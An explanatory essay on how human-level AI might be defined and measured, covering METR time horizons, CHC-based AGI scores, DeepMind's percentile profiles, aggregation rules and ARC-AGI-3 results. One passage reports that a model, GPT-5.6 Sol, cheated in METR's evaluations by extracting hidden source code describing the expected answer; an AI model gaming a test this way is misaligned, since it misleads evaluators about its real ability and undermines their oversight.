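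Economic value is an attractive measure because it can already be measured by wages. But it distorts the picture of ability, since some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. Morris and colleagues would count what a system could do, whether or not people allow it to. They also want every list of tasks to include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Nobody can list every task a person might face, so the ability to learn an unfamiliar one has to stand in for the tasks left out.

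Even within cognitive work, the choice of tasks can decide which system looks best. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Astra leads overall, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable leads 167 to 164.

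Tasks that are easy to grade probably make machines look more capable than they are. Companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the result. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR has started to include tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A benchmark limited to programming and mathematics would not reveal these weaknesses.

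Anyone defining human-level AI must also decide how many tasks a system has to pass. "All" is a clear standard, but no human would meet it, because everyone is very bad at some tasks. "Most" could mean anything above half. Morris and colleagues use "most" in their definition but expect the right share to be very high, though below 100%, and decline to give a figure.

They also offer two rules of thumb that can conflict. Testers can show that a system isn't AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. But they can assume that a system has reached the level if it passes the majority of a broad benchmark, including new tasks that the testers add. A system that passes 90% of such a benchmark but can't reliably read an analogue clock would fail by the first rule and pass by the second. Morris and colleagues expect any remaining failures to be too specialized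 to matter in practice, but systems as jagged as today's can fail at quite ordinary tasks.

### Where the system ends

A language model can be tested without tools and without room to write out its reasoning, which is called its chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests Astra this way to estimate how long a task it can manage under those conditions. The estimate can only be rough. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the estimate also had to rely on ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, all of which Astra is assumed to fail.

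Testing a model without a harness shows what it can do unaided, which is useful to know, but few people use a model that way. It can also make the model look incompetent, as an accountant would without paper or a spreadsheet. Burnell and colleagues prefer to include the harness, which avoids this problem but makes the result depend heavily on engineering outside the model. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, differed by 37 points between two harnesses.

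If an AI system can use tools, the people it is compared with should have the same ones, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. They note that tools can change what a test measures. A history quiz that normally tests memory becomes a test of searching when contestants can use the internet. Morris and colleagues think the right choice depends on the task. For example, a driver with none of a modern car's safety technology is a poor comparison when deciding whether a self-driving car is safe enough.

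A system's rating can also depend on who uses it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" because it drew better than most people, but they thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, since most users didn't know how to write good instructions for it. Testers would need skilled operators if the threshold is for what a system can do at its best, and ordinary customers if it is for the system's likely effects.

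Finally, a company can run many copies at once. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newsletter review by early users of the model, describes Astra directing other agents, including some that run on other models, and checking their work. It isn't obvious whether such a group can be compared fairly with one person or only with a team.

Copies can help a great deal even without dividing up the work. If a system solves a problem one time in ten and 20 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But somebody has to recognize the right answer among the 20, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and hard for a research plan. Extra copies therefore help most where machines are already strongest, and a threshold that allows unlimited copies will be met much earlier for mathematics than for management.

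### How often, how fast and at what price

METR's time horizons show how much the required success rate matters. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR measures the difficulty of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, by how long skilled professionals take to do them. METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the model would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled professional two hours, and the model usually finishes them several times faster.

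OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, later that year, were 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but 27 minutes at 80%. The horizon therefore roughly doubled within months at a 50% success rate but barely changed at 80%.

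Stricter requirements shrink the horizon further. METR's curve has roughly the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons give a b of about 0.81. If the curve held at the extremes, its 95% horizon would be about 4 minutes and its 99% horizon about 30 seconds. That last figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

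A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a system always fails with tasks that it fails only some of the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies would help with the tasks that had mixed results but probably not with those it always failed.

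The newest horizons are the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few tasks of that length to be more exact, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks are unreliable. An article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. These figures may not be Astra's, because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though a drop of that size is plausible because it is close to the one for Opus 4.5.

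The human side of the comparison is uncertain too. METR mostly uses the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and ignores those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models improve than of whether a model has passed a fixed threshold, such as eight hours.

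Someone also has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon METR measured depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. An employer would be unlikely to count them as completed work, but someone worried about what a model could do to a computer system might count them as evidence of ability.

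OpenAI's charter doesn't mention time or cost, so a system that outperformed people at a thousand times the cost could satisfy its wording without replacing anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Giving the time with the score lets readers judge whether a system would be useful for a particular job. Latent.Space puts the cost of using Astra as an AI engineer at under $6 an hour, so a price limit would exclude very little for that kind of work. It would matter more for a system that needed 20 copies to get one good answer.

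### One system, ten settings

An invented system, Tern, shows how these choices combine. Testers give it 100 tasks, 70 cognitive and 30 physical. Tern has no body, so it fails all the physical ones. At the starting settings, it passes a task if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult in at least half of its attempts, using its normal harness with no limit on time or cost. It counts as human-level if it passes more than half of the cognitive tasks. Each of the other rows changes only the settings listed in it.

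| Settings | Tasks passed | Share | Human-level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 56 of 70 | 80% | Yes |
| Typical adult | 66 of 70 | 94% | Yes |
| Typical adult, must pass every task | 66 of 70 | 94% | No |
| Top tenth of skilled adults | 30 of 70 | 43% | No |
| Top tenth of skilled adults, best of 20 copies | 38 of 70 | 54% | Yes |
| Model without its harness | 34 of 70 | 49% | No |
| Must succeed in nine attempts out of ten | 31 of 70 | 44% | No |
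| Physical tasks included | 56 of 100 | 56% | Yes |
| No slower or more expensive than a person | 41 of 70 | 59% | Yes |
| Physical tasks included, and no slower or more expensive | 41 of 100 | 41% | No |

Tern is the same system in every row. Adding the physical tasks alone doesn't change the verdict, and neither does limiting time and cost alone, but doing both reverses it. Parties to a contract therefore can't negotiate these terms one at a time and assume that each is harmless. They also need to agree on the terms before the test, because anyone who chooses them after seeing the scores can get either verdict.

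The right settings depend on how the result will be used. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would want to compare Tern with top experts and allow it many copies, because an attacker can fail 19 times as long as one attempt succeeds. A hospital that wants to hand over its paperwork needs only average professional quality, but it needs that nearly every time. On these figures, the regulator should treat Tern as having met the threshold, but the hospital should wait before handing over its paperwork.

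## Testing ability by ability against human scores

Tern's score of 56 out of 70 doesn't show which abilities it lacks. The 14 tasks it failed could come from many subjects, or they could all depend on memory. To find out, testers can build a cognitive profile by scoring each mental ability separately and comparing each score with human scores. That takes many tests, but Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever be enough.

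Hendrycks and colleagues proposed such a profile in October 2025 in *A Definition of AGI*, and Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed another in March 2026. Both groups divide cognition into ten parts, but they use different lists and different ways of deciding what counts as human-level.

### Ten abilities from research on human intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which nearly all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists built it from about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together across people. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a detail, at the bottom.

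The theory doesn't require exactly ten abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the definition with CHC theory and counts 16 broad abilities in a version of the theory by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the AGI definition. The definition drops smell, touch and most bodily movement. It also merges some of the remaining abilities and splits long-term memory into storing new information and retrieving what is already stored.

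Each of the ten abilities is worth 10% of an "AGI score", and a system counts as AGI at 100%. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2% each. To earn the 2% for common sense, a system must exceed 85% on a public benchmark about everyday physics and 80% on another about everyday morality, with internet search switched off. The science part uses Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary school students take for university credit. The top mark in one subject earns 1%, and the top mark in two or more earns the full 2%.

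The definition is the list of tasks, and the benchmarks are mostly evidence that a system can do them. A grader who suspects that a model has memorized a benchmark can therefore try other questions or a newer test. The definition doesn't go out of date when a benchmark does, but much depends on the grader's judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may give different scores, and they expect readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable. That is workable in research, but two companies with money at stake would need to agree on the grader first.

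| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a dropped glass bottle | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
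| Long-term memory storage | remember an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil, or recall a fact without inventing one | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | react quickly to a picture | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 no longer had any gaps in mathematics or in reading and writing, but both models scored zero on all parts of long-term memory storage. They could use information from the current conversation but didn't retain it afterward. Both also hallucinated, or invented facts, too often to earn any of the 4% available for avoiding hallucinations.

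Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system's strengths can hide such gaps through workarounds they call "capability contortions". For example, engineers often make up for a missing long-term memory by putting a whole archive of documents into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. This takes a lot of computing power, and they argue that it fails for work that builds up over days or weeks. An employer might not mind how a system remembers a client's name, but the method matters more if it stops working on longer projects.

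Nobody seems to have published a full score for any model after GPT-5. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* was still using the 2025 scores. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5 with a suitable harness, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. GPT-5's 57% therefore doesn't show how close GPT-6 Astra is to 100%. The AGI Society found that Astra's other published results leave some proposed dimensions of general intelligence untested, so they don't show this either.

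A score of 100% might not be enough for every purpose. Todd expects any such list to omit some abilities because they are hard to benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of several ways to define AGI, points out that the CHC-based definition leaves out autonomous action and doesn't specify whether a system may wait for instructions at every step. A system might pass all the tests and still be unable to run a month-long project alone.

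### DeepMind's percentile profiles

Burnell and colleagues draw on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more widely. Eight of their ten faculties are basic ones:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

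The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic faculties to work together. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate category for attention, learning or metacognition, though parts of these appear under other headings. Speed is on their list but not on DeepMind's. Burnell and colleagues would report it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

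The DeepMind framework covers what a system can do, regardless of how. A system that remembers last week's meeting by saving notes to a file could therefore get credit for memory if the notes are part of the system under test. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more likely to treat the notes as a workaround, and so might rate the same system's memory as poor.

Testing has three stages. First, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and should include some that people find easy and machines find hard. Testers should keep the tasks private so that nobody can train a system on them. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.

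Second, a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues skip this step and define human level by a set of pass marks. Some are demanding, such as the top mark in an Advanced Placement exam, which often puts a student in about the top fifth of those who take it. The researchers acknowledge that a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered everything on the test, which is more than having a university degree.

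Third, testers calculate the share of people the system outperforms in each faculty. If it reasons better than 620 people out of 1,000, it is at the 62nd percentile for reasoning. Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system below the median in any faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world work. One above the median in all ten should do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best person's score as a benchmark because a sample gives an unreliable estimate of the maximum.

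Percentiles have the advantage of being based on real people's scores, but they can exaggerate small differences. If 90% of people answer every question on an easy test correctly, a system that gets one question in a hundred wrong ranks in the bottom tenth. Percentiles can also make a system look better than it is at skills that few people have, such as translating Finnish. Testers can avoid both problems by choosing tasks on which people's scores are well spread out and by reporting the raw scores too.

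The same system can also give different answers when it repeats a task. Burnell and colleagues therefore want every percentile reported with its uncertainty. A system at the 52nd percentile, give or take ten points, hasn't clearly passed the median.

The profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems, because many of the necessary tests didn't exist. Burnell and colleagues found the largest gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To help fill those gaps, Google announced a competition based on the paper's framework, with $200,000 in prizes, on Kaggle, its data science contest platform. Entrants had from March 17 to April 16, 2026 to build tests of those four faculties or of executive functions, and Google planned to announce the winners on June 1.

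Lothian (2026), in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, describes one contest entry, a benchmark named Optimizer for the executive functions track. Lothian says the contest's premise is that current benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so people can't tell from a score whether a model solved a new problem or recognized an old one. The competition addressed only the first of the three stages. A new test still needs private items, an outside check and a representative human sample before researchers can use it to place a system on DeepMind's scale.

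### Turning ten scores into one verdict

A contract or a law usually needs a yes-or-no answer, so somebody has to choose an aggregation rule to get one from the ten scores. The choice greatly affects the result for GPT-5, whose scores, as percentages of the maximum for each ability, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30.

| Aggregation rule | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|
| Average of the ten scores | 57% |
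| Middle of the ten scores (median) | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0% |
| Weakest score | 0% |
| Number of abilities at 80% or more | 3 of 10 |

The average lets high scores on some abilities make up for low scores on others. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage, and so would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

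The geometric mean penalizes low scores much more than the average does. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. That is reasonable for abilities that are useless without each other, but it makes the result very sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% instead of 0% on memory storage, its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to 39%, and its average only from 57% to 57.1%. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues describe current models' memory storage as "near 0%" in one place and score it as exactly 0% in another.

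Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between these rules. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, because human abilities depend on one another. Poor working memory, for example, limits how well people reason. His measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable strictness, p:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. With p = 0.5, it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, which reduces the influence of the highest scores. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. As p falls without limit, only the lowest score matters.

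Fourati doesn't choose a single p. He calculates the result for every p from −1 to 1 and averages them:

coherence score = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

| Strictness | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the sum of the ten scores listed earlier. A larger discrepancy is in the geometric mean, which is given as 16% but should be zero because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. The formula doesn't work with a score of zero when p is negative, so Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, and a different tiny number would give a different geometric mean. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice. It would be about 22%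 instead of 24% with a true zero for memory storage.

As evidence that the stricter score is more realistic, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, which is closer to the model's stricter score of 24% than to its average. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ten human-referenced scores are on different scales. Making the puzzles easier would break the match without changing GPT-5.

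Fourati also applies his formula to four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 17 ordinary benchmarks. Some models with similar averages have quite different coherence scores. These results don't update the 57% figure because the benchmarks don't cover the ten CHC abilities.

A stricter rule also makes the score depend more on how the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scored 70% for reasoning overall but zero on one small part of it, inferring a hidden rule from feedback. When Fourati uses the geometric mean within reasoning as well, weighted by the value of each part, the 70% falls to 19%. Hearing falls from 60% to nearly zero, partly because GPT-5 failed at rhythm and musical judgment, each worth a tenth of that ability. Yet many intelligent people can't hold a beat, and a deaf person would do badly on the whole category without lacking general intelligence.

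The same complaint applies to the weights. McGrew's version of CHC theory treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, but the AGI definition counts them separately, giving them 20% of the total. Combining them and weighting the nine remaining abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score to 61%. Doubling the weight of knowledge, literacy and mathematics would raise it to 66%, while doubling the weight of the three memory abilities would lower it to 50%.

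Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their equal weights, chosen to reward breadth, are only one reasonable choice. They could better defend the weights by pointing out that they can't change whether a system qualifies, because the definition requires 100% and a system reaches that only with full marks in everything. The weights affect only how far away a system appears to be. The same is true of all the averages in Fourati's family. The aggregation rule affects the verdict only when someone sets the threshold below 100%, as the parties to a contract might well do to allow for a faulty test or a few harmless gaps.

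Even a score of 100% depends on which abilities and pass marks people choose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the definition credit for taking its ten categories from an existing theory. A company can't quietly drop its system's weakest category after seeing the scores. But CHC theory doesn't determine the weights, how to adapt the tests to machines, or who certifies the result. Those are later decisions about AI, and the theory's long record with people can't justify them.

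### Why most people would fail

Very few people would score above the median in all ten abilities, even though the standard sounds like a description of someone slightly better than average. If the abilities were independent, each person would have a one-in-two chance of being above the median in each, and a chance of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, of being above it in all ten.

Human abilities are correlated, as the general factor g shows. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to 1 in 11.

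In a simple model, each of a person's ten scores is the sum of a general part G, which is the same for all ten, and a specific part S, which is different for each. These 11 parts are independent draws from the same normal distribution, centred on zero. G then accounts for half the variance of each score, so any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The person is above the median in an ability when G + S is greater than zero, which means S is greater than −G. To be above the median in all ten, the person needs −G to be smaller than all ten specific parts. Since the distribution is symmetric, −G behaves like another draw from it, so the chance that it is the smallest of the 11 numbers, and that the person is above the median in all ten abilities, is 1 in 11.

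A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, because g typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people. For ten equally correlated abilities, g accounts for (1 + 9r)/10 of the differences, where r is the correlation, so r would be between 0.33 and 0.56. Between about 1 in 23 and 1 in 9 people would then be above the median in all ten abilities.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system whose DeepMind profile is above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the people it beats at reasoning aren't all the same people it beats at social cognition. With correlations of 0.5 between faculties, a system exactly at the median in all ten would outperform only 1 person in 11 in every faculty. Another 1 in 11 would outperform it in every faculty, and the remaining 9 in 11 would be better at some and worse at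 others.

On the same assumptions, only about 1 person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten abilities, though "better than 99% of people" might suggest 1 in 100. A system that reached that level would be well beyond what most people mean by human-level.

The median can still be a reasonable threshold for a machine, because an employer may want an assistant with no serious weaknesses, even though few people are like that. But it is too high if the aim is to match a typical person. For half of all people to pass, the threshold would have to be about the 14th percentile in every ability, again assuming correlations of 0.5. A low minimum for each ability and a higher requirement for the average would come closer to describing an ordinary competent adult.

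### When the questions are in the training data

A model trained on a test's answers can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. This could affect the CHC-based definition because many of its suggested benchmarks are public. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions or using similar new ones. If a model gives the right current through a 10-ohm resistor but fails when the numbers change, it has probably memorized the answer.

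DeepMind's proposal to keep the items private is safer, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions are fair, so Burnell and colleagues also call for an independent audit. Even when the items are secret, a company can still train its system on the type of task. If it knows that a test of attention will require systems to ignore distracting information, it can generate a million practice problems of that sort. The practice may produce a real skill, or only a trick that works on one format. Testing the same faculty in several formats, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, helps show which.

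### Whether a test means the same thing for a machine

Even if nobody cheats, a high score on a human test may not mean the same thing for an AI as for a person. Psychologists ask people to repeat lists of digits because those who remember more tend to be better at other things, such as reasoning. A simple computer program can store a million digits and can't reason at all, so we couldn't infer anything about its other abilities from a perfect score.

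This can happen with language models too. GPT-4 got full marks for the text part of working memory but zero for on-the-spot reasoning. One model is limited evidence, and GPT-4 scored zero on the other parts of working memory. Still, a psychologist would be surprised by an adult who could easily hold and rearrange a list in memory but failed every test of deduction, planning and rule-finding.

Scores can also correlate for different reasons in machines than in people. Besides general progress over time and tuning to benchmarks, Krakauer points to the overlapping text that models learn from. He cites a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, in which one general factor explained about 66% of the differences in scores. They concluded that the scores reflected "achievement", which is closer to accumulated knowledge than to the ability to solve new problems.

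The best answer to this objection is to avoid relying on the correlations. Hendrycks and colleagues test deduction, planning and musical judgment directly instead of inferring them from a good memory score. Burnell and colleagues likewise want separate tasks for each faculty, and they treat doubts about what a test measures as a source of uncertainty in the results. Direct testing works for the abilities on the list, but it doesn't show how a system will do at an untested job, which employers and regulators often want to know.

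Psychologists have long records linking people's test scores to their performance at school and work. Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers have yet to establish how an AI system's weakness in one faculty affects real tasks. They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long projects, which is plausible, but they offer no measurements to show it. Until such measurements exist, a company that wants to use a system for a particular job should also test it on that job, as Burnell and colleagues advise.

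## Testing with unfamiliar problems and with paid work

Goldfeder and colleagues divide definitions of AGI by whether they require a system to do tasks straight away or only to be able to learn them. The AI researcher François Chollet would measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of paid work instead. GPT-6 Astra currently gets almost full marks on Chollet's latest test, but it completes only about a fifth of the projects in a test built from real freelance jobs.

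### Intelligence as efficient learning

When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because they had to learn the game using an ability that would also have helped them with other tasks. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that we can't infer this from a chess program's skill. Its programmers may have written the knowledge in, or trained it on far more games than anyone could play. With enough built-in knowledge or enough data, developers can reach any level of skill at a task. A program's skill at one task therefore doesn't demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn many new skills.

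Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from what it has met before. If two students reach the same level of French, one after three months of lessons and the other after ten years, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

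This gives Chollet an answer to the common complaint that critics of AI change the standard whenever a machine meets it. In his view, critics were right to deny that a chess program was thinking, because the intelligence belonged to the researchers who wrote it. But he accepts that testing skill alone is appropriate when the skill is all anyone wants. A hospital buying software to read X-rays, for example, doesn't need it to be able to learn unrelated skills.

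Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chollet's definition because he calls human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction. But they think definitions based on learning are easier to test than OpenAI's, because how fast a system adapts to a new task is an obvious measure, while OpenAI's definition requires an ever-growing list of tasks. This comparison seems too generous to Chollet's approach, because somebody still has to choose the new tasks.

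### Games without instructions

Chollet's first benchmark, in 2019, consisted of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning.

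The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". A player needs to understand only basic things, such as that objects persist and bounce off each other. The designers also rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. They published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

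The score depends on how many moves a player needs on first meeting a game. For each completed level,

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the system made. A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. The foundation caps the credit for beating the baseline, so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for poor play elsewhere.

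Later levels count for more because they combine the rules of earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a player who finishes only the first three at the baseline pace gets 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can compute for any length of time between moves without losing points.

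### Who sets the human baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public who played the games at a test centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed it. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's move count, but found that this depended too much on luck.

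The ARC Prize Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least one person solved each game. This is much weaker than saying that a typical person could solve them all. For the 25 public games, the foundation lists 342 attempts and 145 complete solutions, a success rate of 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

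Ordinary players' scores are correspondingly low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but the estimate is believable because so many games were left unfinished.

The foundation's launch slogan, "100% human-solvable, <1% AI solved", compares two different measures. The human figure counts games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure squares each system's efficiency and averages it over every game. A score of 100% on the AI measure describes an imaginary player who completes every level of every game as efficiently as the typical successful person, which is well above the performance of a typical adult. A pseudonymous critic, momom2, called the slogan "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen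 its analysis to get a striking result. That is too harsh, since the foundation published its selection rule and the replays of the public games.

### Astra's two scores

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

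| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. With the Provider Adapter, the score hardly changes with reasoning effort. This suggests that Astra could work out nearly all the games and lost most of its points because it did not retain what it had worked out. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Preserving that model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

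ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. In an early trial, a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. A score like that mostly measures the engineers' ingenuity. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, uses general memory features that OpenAI also uses in its ordinary products.

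The 99.9% figure is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember their own thoughts between moves. The 62.7% figure is more useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. It also shows that Astra isn't very good at deciding what to write down. ARC Prize now reports both, though it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

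### Why a full score doesn't prove AGI

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. It acknowledges that Astra has now surpassed people on its measure, but still declines to call Astra AGI.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games cover only a small part of that range. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Someone learning to manage a team or run a school has none of these advantages. Failing the games would be good evidence that a system isn't AGI, because it would lack an ability many people have. A system that passed might still be unable to learn other skills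 that people can.

"As efficiently" also covers less than it seems to. Chollet's definition accounts for everything a system knew beforehand, but the score counts only moves within a game. It leaves out the vast amount of text and practice used to train Astra, an omission Joscha Bach objects to. It also leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted. The foundation admits that reducing every kind of efficiency to a count of moves was an "opinionated decision".

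Researchers also disagree about what the games test. People see a coloured picture, while models receive the grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, more than planning, determines the scores. *ARC-AGI-3* says that perception isn't the limiting factor, because models with the right harness can solve some games in the same text format. That shows the format doesn't make the games impossible, but it could still make them harder.

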